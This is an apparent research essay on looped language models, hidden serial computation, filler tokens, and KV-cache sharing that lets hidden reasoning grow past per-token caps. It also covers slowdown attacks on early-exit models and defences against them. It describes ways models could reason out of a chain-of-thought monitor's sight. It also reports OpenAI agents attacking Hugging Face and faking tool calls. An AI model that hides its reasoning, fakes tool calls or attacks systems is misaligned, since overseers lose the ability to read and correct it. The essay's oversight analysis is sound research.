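The delay falls mostly on the attacker's own requests. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), between half and three quarters of the requests to a server were adversarial. Other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, because the server could start and finish short requests while the long ones continued.

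Longer readable text costs money but doesn't necessarily weaken oversight, because it adds very little to opaque serial depth. The model still has to write out any reasoning that doesn't fit into one pass, although the overseer has more to read and can more easily miss an important sentence. This argument fails if the added text isn't readable.

### How much does the text change depth?

The difficulty of the text seems to have little influence on what happens inside the loop in the looped models released so far. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of these models on maths problems at five levels of difficulty. The number of times a model's top choice changed during the loop differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where it rose from 1.3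 to 1.7 per token as the numbers in the problem grew from one digit to three. Longer numbers might therefore make Huginn loop for longer under a rule that stops once its prediction settles.

Writing text may also be a poor way for a model to get more depth from such a rule. In six of the eight models, the top choice after one loop was already the final one for between 76% and 89% of generated tokens. Predictions took longer to settle at prompt tokens than at generated tokens in every model except Huginn and LoopUS, a looped model made from Qwen3-1.7B.

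When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the Ouro models for six loops, the gate stopped 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top prediction had become final, which leaves few loops for any text to add. Thresholds that let tokens stop earlier leave more room, but neighbouring tokens usually stop at the same loop, so individual words probably have little effect there too.

These measurements cover ordinary text, so they don't rule out a stronger effect from words chosen to influence the gate. They also track only the next-token prediction. A loop that leaves this prediction unchanged could still store intermediate results that the model uses when processing later tokens.

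A token can also get extra loops because of other tokens. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, ran 32 sequences together on a model with 370 million parameters. On average, tokens stopped after 2.8 loops but each pass took 4.4, because the program continued until the last token had stopped. Tokens that stopped earlier kept their predictions but continued to write keys and values for the deeper loops. Text in one user's answer could therefore raise the computation for another user's answer, and later tokens in that second answer could use the extra keys and values.

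### Can a model change its internal state on request?

Ordinary language models can shift some of their internal states when a prompt asks them to. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested this in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. The experiment had three steps:

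1. Choose a direction in the model's hidden states, and label sentences 0 or 1 according to where the states they produce fall along it.
2. Put up to 256 labelled sentences in the prompt.
3. Ask the model to imitate one of the labels, and measure whether its hidden state moves the right way.

In one version, the model wrote its own sentence, so it could affect the stopping rule through the text. In the other, the program supplied a fixed sentence, so the model could affect the rule only through its layers, by changing how it processed the words.

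The models could shift their internal states both when they wrote their own text and when the sentence was fixed, but the shift was much smaller with a fixed sentence, and close to zero in early layers. They had the most control over a direction that separated moral from immoral behaviour, and the least over directions that explained little of the variation in their states. Larger models generally had more control. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own text, it could sometimes push its state further in the chosen direction than ordinary sentences did.

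An exit gate also defines a direction in the hidden state, so a looped model might be able to steer its gate in a similar way. But the models that Li and colleagues tested had labels showing where earlier sentences fell along the direction. Ouro doesn't feed the gate's output back into its hidden state, and its text doesn't record how many loops each token used. The gate's direction may also have no clear meaning in words, which would make it harder for the model to steer along it.

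Another difficulty is where the gate takes its input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift built up through the layers but shrank sharply at the last one. Ouro's gate uses the state at the end of each loop, after the last layer of the block. The comparison is loose, however, because Ouro passes that state to the next loop, while Llama's last layer is used only to predict a token.

Models have some access to what their internal states represent. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they can often report which of two competing beliefs is dominant, and that changing the hidden state changes the report. But a model that can report a belief may still be unable to tell how many loops the last token took.

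### Filler tokens and unwritten calculations

A model can use extra text for hidden computation even when the text contains nothing about the problem. Such text can consist of filler tokens, which are dots, counting sequences or other fixed strings placed between a question and its answer. Some earlier models needed training with special pause tokens to benefit from filler tokens, but several recent large models benefit without that training.

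In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and four-digit multiplication. The models had to answer without writing any steps, either immediately or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
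|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The gains depend on the model, the task and the kind of filler, and they are small compared with those from written reasoning. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve because it got at least 98.5% right on both tasks without filler.

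Filler can also help with a calculation that never appears in the answer. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5% of those cases without filler and 44.5% with it. Filler made no significant difference on two harder conditions of the same kind.

In most of these tests, the program supplied the filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) provide the closest thing to direct evidence that a model can gain hidden computation from its own text, in *Reading Between the Dots*. They showed Kimi K2.5, an open model, some examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 28.7% without filler. The gain is about the same when the program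 supplies the filler, so those attempts were probably not just the easy cases. But the model was following instructions and examples, and didn't discover the strategy itself.

Brauer and colleagues also found intermediate results in the hidden states at the filler positions of two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one test, they copied the filler's stored keys and values from one problem into another. The first problem's answer then rose from about 236th to 15th place among the model's candidates for the second, which shows that the filler held information that influenced the answer. With a language model's help, the researchers could recover the intermediate results 82% to 94% of the time, so someone with access to the hidden states can detect some of what the text leaves out.

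This hidden computation doesn't require more depth, because filler, like repeating the problem in the prompt, only gives the model more positions to work in at each layer. Brauer and colleagues found that the steps of a calculation appeared in the same layer order as in a single pass, but spread across the filler dots. In some of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, filler helped even when it couldn't attend to the question, so part of the gain must have another cause.

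Filler might work less well in a model with a confidence rule. After "41 42 43", the next token is easy to predict, so the model would probably stop early and do little computation at that position. To get both extra positions and full depth, a model would need to write text that looked uninformative but was still hard to predict.

Developers can also train models to reason in tokens with no ordinary meaning, such as the reserved abstract tokens in *Thinking Without Words* (2026). Unlike a row of identical dots, a varied sequence of these tokens can carry results from one pass to the next. Longer text would then add depth through tokens that people can't read and that Sheffield and colleagues' criteria would not count as readable.

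### How training can raise depth without intent

Training can teach a gate to use more depth even if the model has no access to the gate and doesn't represent computing more as a goal. Training pushes Ouro's gate towards its last loop, and it can push any gate trained to reduce the model's errors in the same way, so that the gate learns to allow more loops wherever they improve the result.

Wu and colleagues saw depth rise in this way when they trained looped models with a maximum of eight loops. They used a penalty to pull the gate towards an average of about three loops. When the penalty was weak, the expected number of loops climbed well past three during training. Tokens ran for more than six loops even under a rule that let them exit as soon as their cumulative exit probability reached 5%. A penalty ten times stronger brought the average down to about three loops under a rule that stopped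 tokens at 30%.

A penalty can also lower the predicted number of loops without lowering the number the model runs. In another set of models, which learned from a weighted blend of the states from all eight loops, the gate predicted an average of fewer than four loops, but the models ran 7.6 to 7.9. A token stopped only when its cumulative stopping probability reached 90%, so any token with more than 10% of its probability on the eighth loop had to run all eight. For example, a token with a 33% chance of stopping at the first loop and an 18% chance at the eighth could have a predicted average of 3.7 loops but would still run all eight.

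Reinforcement learning can make the trade-off between depth and reward explicit. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which trains a looped model to answer questions about videos, scores each possible stopping point as

U = c − λr

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r is the number of extra loops, and λ is a small charge per loop. If λ is 0.01, three extra loops cost 0.03, so they are worthwhile whenever they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than three percentage points. The charge discourages loops that don't help, but a hard question can easily justify all of them. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) goes further and rewards only a low task error, with no charge for loops.

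Whether the rest of the model can learn to influence the gate depends on where the error signals go. In the video model, error signals from the stopping head don't pass back into the network that supplies its inputs. The head can learn when more depth helps, but this part of training can't teach the network to produce states that make the head choose more depth. When the gate and the network train together, as in Ouro's main training, these signals can reach the network.

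Penalizing computation during training makes models use less of it, sometimes too little. When Mishra and colleagues applied a fixed penalty from the start to small Ouro-style models, the models did their work in the first loop and the later loops changed almost nothing. Increasing the penalty gradually avoided this. When the penalty applied to the average over a batch, the models stopped early on easy tokens such as commas and spaces. Training could therefore shift loops from punctuation to tokens where silent reasoning improves the answer, without raising the average number of loops.

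The stopping rule would probably have to be active during reinforcement learning for training to change the model's wording as well. Suppose one way of starting a solution averages two loops per token and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, while another averages four loops and leads to a correct answer 64% of the time. Rewarding correct answers would favour the second opening, even though the reward didn't include depth. A reader might mistake the change for a harmless habit of style. Nobody has published a test of this.

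The closest experiment gave a mostly negative result. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on prompts whose examples contained filler, and rewarded only the answers. On multiplication, the model settled within about 30 training steps on a few kinds of filler, mainly colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet, so the reward did change the filler it wrote. But the filler raised the chance that at least one of eight answers was right by only about one percentage point, and neither this training nor training on examples produced a lasting benefit. Written reasoning usually helps much more, so training that rewards correct answers is likely to favour it unless the developer also penalises length.

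### Where the evidence stops

Experiments support parts of this path, but in different models. Kimi K2.5 gained hidden computation from text it wrote, but it has no gate that varies its depth. The gates in Wu and colleagues' experiments learned to use nearly all the available loops, but the models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and were tested on predicting text, not on reasoning silently. Huginn and Ouro can vary how many loops they run, but Huginn gains little from extra loops when it can't write out its steps. It is still conjecture that a model could choose words that lead to more loops and then use those loops for reasoning its text doesn't show.

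Researchers could test this directly with the version of Ouro that Mishra and colleagues modified to skip loops. They could show the model sentences labelled with the number of loops each one used, ask it to write text that uses more, and check whether it improves at arithmetic it does without writing out the steps. They could then repeat the test without the labels to see whether the model has any access to its own gate.

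Training pressure on the gate is the more immediate concern, because it can raise computation without the model having self-knowledge or choosing its words carefully. Retraining a model for better answers may also increase the number of loops it uses, so a depth measurement from the previous version could be too low for the new one.

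## Does a cap on each token limit hidden reasoning over a whole answer?

A cap on each token limits hidden reasoning over a whole answer only if text is the only way to pass results from a late stage of one token's computation to an early stage of the next token's. Ordinary transformers meet this condition. A looped model may not if its loops share space in the KV cache, because each token can then continue the hidden computation of the token before it. The longest possible chain of hidden steps then grows with the length of the answer, even though no token exceeds its cap.

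This became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra amid reports that it was a looped model.

### What has OpenAI confirmed about Astra?

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra's better performance would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the claim came from an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development, and the technique was recurrent depth, another name for looping.

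Reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless". Wildeford noted that after several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

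Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was confused and that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. The one figure he gave was for the depth of Astra's computation graph, which he said is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

That figure is almost all that OpenAI has confirmed about Astra's depth. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much Astra uses looping, which would confirm that it loops. But Pachocki's statement, which Raschka (2026) quotes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doesn't mention loops, and OpenAI referred Hashim to that statement when he asked for details. Raschka thinks Astra very probably loops, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement.

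The figure is also hard to interpret because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that the company's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate they project for ordinary transformers, depth would take about three and a half years to double.

Pachocki also didn't specify whether the figure covers one token or a whole answer. The two are the same for an ordinary transformer, but whether they are the same for a looped model depends on how the program stores keys and values.

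### How a shared cache carries hidden work forward

In the simplest looped design, each loop has its own slot in the KV cache. A token at loop 3 reads what earlier tokens stored at loop 3, so information never moves back to an earlier loop. If the cap is ten loops, the longest chain of hidden reasoning is ten loops, no matter how long the text is.

Separate slots take up a lot of memory. To save some of it, Geiping and colleagues, who designed Huginn, described giving the model a fixed number of slots that the loops reuse in rotation. They noted that early loops then read the results of later ones, which creates "a computation that is deeper than the current number of recurrence steps".

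Maarten Baert pointed out in September 2026 what this could mean for oversight. In his example, the cap is ten loops and there are five slots:

1. The first token runs ten loops. Loops 1 to 5 fill the five slots, and loops 6 to 10 then overwrite them. Slot 1 now holds keys and values from loop 6.
2. The second token starts loop 1 and reads slot 1. It therefore receives a result that already has five loops of work behind it.
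3. The second token continues to its own loop 6 and stores the new result in slot 1.
4. The third token reads that result at its loop 1, and the process repeats.

Each new token therefore adds five loops to the longest chain:

| Tokens written | Longest chain, separate slots | Longest chain, five shared slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 loops | 10 loops |
| 2 | 10 loops | 15 loops |
| 100 | 10 loops | 505 loops |
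| 1,000 | 10 loops | 5,005 loops |

Sheffield and colleagues, who cite Baert, agree that depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens in this design. If one loop takes 2,496 steps, as in the earlier example of a 32-layer model, ten loops with separate slots take 24,960 steps. With five shared slots, a 1,000-token answer allows a chain of about 12.5 million steps. By the same measure, no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps.

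The model still has to write tokens to get this depth, but those tokens don't have to contain its reasoning. They could be filler while intermediate results pass through the stored keys and values.

Attacks that lengthen an answer would then matter much more for oversight. By adding ten tokens to the input, Si and colleagues made a small reasoning model write an average of 1,340 more tokens on one set of maths questions. Those extra tokens add almost nothing to the longest hidden chain in an ordinary model, but they would add 6,700 loops in Baert's example. An attacker would not need to defeat the stopping rule or the cap on each token to do this.

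Adding slots doesn't necessarily fix the problem. If Baert's model had nine slots, only loop 10 would have to share one, and it would share slot 1 with the first loop. The next token's first loop would then read a result from the previous token's last loop, and each token would add nine loops instead of five. The growth stops only if every loop has its own slot or the program prevents early loops from reading later ones.

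Not all sharing has this effect. When Mishra and colleagues let Ouro skip loops, a token at loop 4 could read an earlier token's loop 2 if that token had stopped there. This moves information only from earlier loops to later ones, so the longest chain is still four loops.

These chain lengths are upper bounds, and a model would have to learn to carry useful results along the chain. Ordinary training might not teach this, because it usually processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. Every token finishes loop 1 before any token reaches loop 6, so loop 1 has no results from later loops to read. Sharing a cache between loops can also make a model worse. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its layers twice, and its developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes. According to Raschka, this halved the cache but reduced performance, so they released the version with separate caches.

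Some designs without loops also carry hidden results between tokens. Raschka describes *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), in which the model combines the last token's final hidden state with the token it has just written and uses the result as the next input. A cap on each token doesn't limit this hidden chain either. In a test with a one-billion-parameter model, this design shortened written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

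### Can Astra do long calculations silently?

Baert also tested whether Astra is unusually good at long calculations without written reasoning. In each problem, the model gets starting values for a few variables and a list of updates (such as adding one variable to another), and must give one final value. Baert told the models to work out intermediate results as they read and to answer with a single number, then checked that they had used no reasoning tokens.

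He measured each model's 50% horizon, the length of calculation at which it gets half the answers right. Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4.

Baert then found that Astra could sometimes predict the final value without doing every step. For example, dividing a small whole number by a larger one and rounding down always gives 0, so the model can ignore much of what came before. He added two stricter versions of the test, one using only swaps between variables and the other using only addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. These operations can produce any value, which rules out the most obvious shortcuts. Every model did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

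Baert concluded that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor guide to how much a model can reason in sequence without writing anything out. He acknowledged that Astra's lead doesn't prove anything by itself. He also couldn't test Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because Anthropic blocked the requests, so it is unclear whether Astra would stand out against them.

The test does not show that Astra shares its cache in the way Baert described. One reason is that a small increase in depth may greatly increase what a model can do without written reasoning. Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated in *Think Fast* (2026) that 1.3 times as many layers would double the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete this way. Twice the layers would then allow tasks about six times as long, close to Astra's sevenfold lead over GPT-4. This comparison is rough because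 Baert measured calculation steps instead of working time, and the estimate itself is uncertain.

A long list of updates also doesn't always need a long chain of computation. A model could merge swaps in pairs, then merge the results the same way, so that 64 swaps take only six rounds. We don't know whether Astra does this, so its score on swaps can't establish how deep its computation is.

The test is also hard to interpret because its calculations were in the prompt, which programs usually process in large parallel chunks. Hidden chains of the kind Baert described couldn't form within such a chunk, for the same reason that they wouldn't form in ordinary training. They could explain Astra's results only if OpenAI's software processes prompts more sequentially. A better test for a shared cache would have the model write filler of different lengths before answering, and check whether it can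 do longer calculations after longer filler. A gain wouldn't be conclusive either, since filler also helps some models with ordinary caches.

One reader of Baert's argument agreed that the jump in performance was striking, but objected that if Astra did share its cache, OpenAI's public statements about its depth would be close to lies. Another thought cache sharing was a less likely threat than continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. Continual learning would give developers a stronger reason to carry hidden information forward, because it could extend how much a model remembers.

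### Is the loop limit only a setting?

A hard cap on loops protects against a hostile prompt, but the company that runs the model can later raise the cap. After the report about Astra, Greenblatt and others worried that OpenAI might have trained it to use many loops and might be running it with only a few. If so, OpenAI could easily increase Astra's hidden reasoning as soon as a competitor pulled ahead.

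Huginn's developers trained it with an average of about 32 loops and could run it at 64 without retraining. An ordinary model has no setting for the number of loops. To double its layers, a developer usually has to train a deeper model, which is slow and expensive.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Companies have a financial reason to copy it. Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, which compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token. *SMELT* estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

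That saving came from running half of the layers twice, but more loops don't always help. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Ouro gets worse beyond the four loops it was trained for, and Huginn gains little from extra loops when it can't write out its steps. With the methods published so far, a company that wanted a much deeper model would probably have to train it for that depth. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has already done this with Astra.

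The main reply to the alarm is that a looped model is no more dangerous than an ordinary model of equal depth. A 32-layer model that runs twice and a 64-layer model that runs once both put a token through 64 layers before writing the next, so people who accept the risk of the second have little reason to reject the first. Repeating layers might make a model slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights restricts what it can compute. Others argue that looping helps a model learn some operations that an ordinary model can't, which would make monitoring harder. The comparison of Nanbeige with six ordinary models found no sign of extra harm from looping, but it was too small to settle the question.

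This reply holds only if the loops don't share a cache in the way Baert described. It also applies only to a model at its present depth, while the worry about the setting is how quickly that depth could change. Someone could accept that Astra is no riskier than an ordinary model of equal depth and still want OpenAI to commit to a maximum number of loops.

The effect of doubling depth is uncertain. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade the monitor in SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to complete a harmful side task unnoticed. Looping the same layers may have a different effect.

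Dangerous plans might also need less hidden reasoning than researchers once assumed. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents faked some of their tool calls, the commands through which a model uses other software. A model that could plan such a fake without writing out the plan might do its longer reasoning inside the faked calls and hide it from the monitor. But OpenAI was not properly monitoring those agents, so the incident doesn't show that they could have deceived a working monitor.

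### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but people disagree about whether this is because of its architecture or its greater general ability.

The Information linked reduced visibility to the new technique. Pachocki wrote that monitorability was declining across the field "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability to greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo. Both had access to information that outsiders lack, but were also defending their employer's model.

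Raschka offers an outside argument for the same view. Astra's lower monitorability is mostly associated with shorter, less informative chains of thought, and a more capable model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less often. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, writes 80% more tokens for similar performance, yet few people would conclude that Sol is much harder to interpret. Astra also writes fewer tokens than Sol at a given accuracy, though not necessarily fewer overall. This explanation is plausible but doesn't rule out greater depth as a cause, because a deeper model could also write less by doing more of its reasoning without writing it out.

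Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear. They think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly, especially if OpenAI's earlier models were shallower than GPT-4.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), published by OpenAI in November 2026, studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes in one. Some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did lower perplexity (better text prediction) before any later training. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

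These results support part of each explanation. Monitorability can decline without any change in architecture, as Pachocki had argued, but some changes in architecture can make it decline further. The results alone don't establish how much each contributed to Astra's decline. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

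*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a December post by draganover, reached a similar conclusion from other evidence. It found that perplexity correlates strongly with what models can do without written reasoning, and noted that architectural improvements can add to the effect. A limit on loops would not stop silent reasoning from improving, because a model can learn to do more with the same depth.

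If Astra does loop, OpenAI could test the architectural explanation by running the model with different numbers of loops and measuring its monitorability each time, as Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang did with Ouro. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the weights. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice turns that request into a filing to the European AI Office. To answer Baert's question, such a filing would have to state whether loops share a cache and how deep the hidden computation can become over the longest answer the model is allowed to write.

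## Which defences hold when the input is hostile?

Only a limit that the serving program enforces holds against every input, and it caps only the quantity that the program counts. The table ranks the main defences by what they guarantee.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What a hostile input can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on each token's layers or loops | No token goes past the cap | Push every token up to the cap |
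| Fixed capacity for each block | The block's total work doesn't grow | Change which tokens the block processes, or send one token through every block |
| Statistically chosen threshold | Average loss stays within a tolerance if new inputs resemble old ones | Differ from the old ones |
| Learned stopping rule, even one trained against attacks | Nothing below full depth | Reach full depth |
| Monitoring of depth | Nothing in advance | Reach full depth before anyone responds |

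### Limiting what enters a stage

Hard caps and fixed capacities both fit what Gu and colleagues call a work budget, a limit on how many items the program lets into a step whose computation grows with their number. The items could be tokens in a text, candidate objects in a picture or, in a looped model, passes through the loop. The program must apply this limit before that step. Gu and colleagues call this an admission cap, as opposed to an emission cap, which limits only the step's results.

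The main example is a program that draws boxes around the objects in a picture. It proposes thousands of candidate boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates, which takes longer the more candidates there are. Attackers slow it down by making it detect objects that aren't there. In one study, four attacks produced between 152 and 300 final boxes when the maximum was set to 300, and between 6 and 8 when it was lowered to 10. But the program applied this maximum after removing the duplicates, so the slow step took as much computation as before.

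An admission cap, which limited how many objects entered the matching step, worked better in a program that follows objects from one video frame to the next. An attack had raised the tracking time from about 3 milliseconds per frame to 140, and the cap brought it down to 13. In a different tracker, however, another slow step ran before the cap and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking needed under attack.

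In an early-exit model, an admission cap limits the number of layers the program can run. With a cap of 16, it never starts layer 17, however low the confidence at the layer 16 exit. In a looped model, the cap limits the number of loops. A cap of four loops would limit every token in Huginn to 20 layers.

The gate in Ouro's released code affects which loop's prediction is output but not how many loops run, so it works more like an emission cap. Setting it to always output the second loop's prediction would save no computation. For oversight, though, this could be as good as stopping after two loops, as long as the loops don't share KV cache slots. If they do, the extra loops can still influence later tokens.

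In a mixture-of-depths model, the capacity limits how many tokens each routed block admits, but not how many blocks one token enters. The program could also count the routed blocks each token enters and make the token skip the rest after its fourth. That would limit the work on one token but not the length of the longest hidden chain of computation, because the chain can pass from token to token as it moves up through the blocks.

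Gu and colleagues also warn that an attacker can stay within the cap at every stage and still overload the system, unless the program tracks total compute across all stages. A cap of four loops per token still allows 4,000 loops across 1,000 tokens.

### What does a cap cost?

A cap on computation applies equally to hostile and ordinary inputs, so an attacker can't evade it by disguising a hostile input. However, it also cuts short the processing of legitimate inputs that need more computation than it allows. Gu and colleagues point out that the extent of this harm depends on where the operator sets the cap, not on how hard the attacker tries. Setting the cap is easy when there is a natural maximum, such as the number of cars that fit in a street scene. It is harder for reasoning, because nobody knows how difficult the next legitimate question will be.

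The published results for Ouro give some idea of how much accuracy a looped model loses when it runs fewer loops. The table shows the loss in percentage points for the Ouro models, which usually run four loops.

| Model and test | Three loops | Two loops |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, MMLU | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B, average of four benchmarks | 3.7 | 28.4 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, average of six benchmarks | 0.3 | 13.2 |

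In these tests, a cap of three loops therefore reduces performance only a little, while a cap of two reduces it a lot. A cap of three might also limit silent reasoning more than the one-quarter cut in depth suggests. If loops had the same effect as layers, the estimate by Gould and colleagues would imply that going from four loops to three roughly halves the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and going from four to two cuts it to about a sixth. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* predicts that loops add less than separate layers do, so the real reductions may be smaller.

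Some of the loss comes from giving up adaptive depth. Ouro-1.4B scored 2.4 points higher when its gate set the number of loops, averaging about three, than when it always ran three. The difference probably comes from tokens that needed a fourth loop and got it, which a cap of three would prevent.

A low cap can also weaken refusals, as happened when Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran only two loops. A developer who wanted to cap that model at two loops would first have to safety-train it at that depth.

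Researchers disagree widely about how low a cap would need to be. The same article quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument. They told him that limiting a circuit's depth helps significantly only if the limit is very low, and Irving thinks a limit in the hundreds would be a "fake bound". Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, counted a model as relying mainly on text if it performed no more than 100,000 serial operations between readable words. He counts about 400 in one pass through GPT-3, so a looped version could run 250 times between words and still qualify. Irving probably meant layers, and Roger was defining a term rather than proposing a safe limit. Even so, a cap of three or four loops might be much too strict or much too loose.

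A cap on total use can also block legitimate users. Gu and colleagues describe a small device that sends an image to a larger network in the cloud when its own prediction has low confidence. Limits on each user protected customers with accounts, but an attacker with many false identities could still overload the service. A single limit shared by everyone without an account prevented the overload, and the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the service then refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from people without accounts, up from 2.8%.

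### Why statistical guarantees don't stop an attacker

Several methods choose an exit threshold with a mathematical guarantee attached. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, give one of the clearest. They define the loss for each input as the early exit's error minus the full model's error, and look for the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss within a tolerance. They test candidate thresholds on a set of calibration examples and accept one if

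n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of examples, R is the average loss on them, B is the largest possible loss and ε is the tolerance. The second term is a safety margin for having few examples. If n = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, R must be at most 0.0405.

With these settings, the method reduced the number of layers that four image classifiers ran on ImageNet by an average of about 61%. A stricter version, whose threshold meets the tolerance for at least 90% of possible calibration sets, reduced it by about 46%.

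"Safe" here means that stopping early doesn't make the answers much worse. An input that runs through every layer has zero loss, because its answer is the full model's answer. A successful slowdown attack therefore never violates the guarantee. If no threshold meets the tolerance, the method turns early exit off and runs every input at full depth, which is what a slowdown attacker wants.

A company could try to fix this by setting the loss to 1 if a token uses more than three loops and 0 otherwise, with a tolerance of 0.05. The guarantee would then be that no more than about 5% of tokens go past three loops, but it could still hold for the traffic as a whole while failing completely for the hostile prompts it was meant to stop. If one prompt in a thousand is hostile, all prompts lead to answers of similar length, and the hostile ones push every token to a fourth loop, they would add at most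 0.1 percentage points to the average.

Like the guarantees from Schuster and colleagues and from Wynn and colleagues, this one assumes that calibration examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. *SAFE-KD* (2026), which sets a separate threshold for each exit of an image network, relies on a slightly weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that the new input could just as well have been one of the calibration examples, so their order carries no information. An attacker breaks both assumptions by searching for an input that behaves differently from the calibration examples. More calibration data wouldn't help, because it would only improve the company's measurements of ordinary inputs.

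Bajpai and Hanawal try to cope with changing inputs by adjusting the threshold during use. Their program tries several thresholds and increasingly uses those with the highest reward, which rises with reliable confidence and falls with every extra layer. This could help when ordinary traffic changes gradually. But hostile inputs would also affect the choice of threshold, so someone who sent enough of them might shift it for everyone.

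*Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses a stopping rule that might make attacks harder. A model stops writing out its reasoning when its confidence rises above one threshold, or falls below a second one where continuing seems pointless. An early-exit network could use the same rule between layers. DeepSloth tries to minimise confidence at every exit, so its inputs would then stop the network early instead of slowing it down. An attacker who knew about the rule would have to keep confidence between the two thresholds, which is probably harder but not impossible. The lower threshold would also cut off some difficult inputs that need more computation.

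### Can training or proof limit depth?

Training against attacks has given very uneven results. It failed against WAFFLE and only partly protected image networks from DeepSloth. Gu and colleagues describe a more successful attempt by Varma and colleagues, who trained BERT classifiers on texts in which they had randomly swapped about 20% of the words or replaced them with synonyms. SlowBERT had pushed the average exit to layer 11.49, but after the training the average under attack was between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than the original model's average on ordinary text. However, the training reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points, and the result doesn't rule out a better attack.

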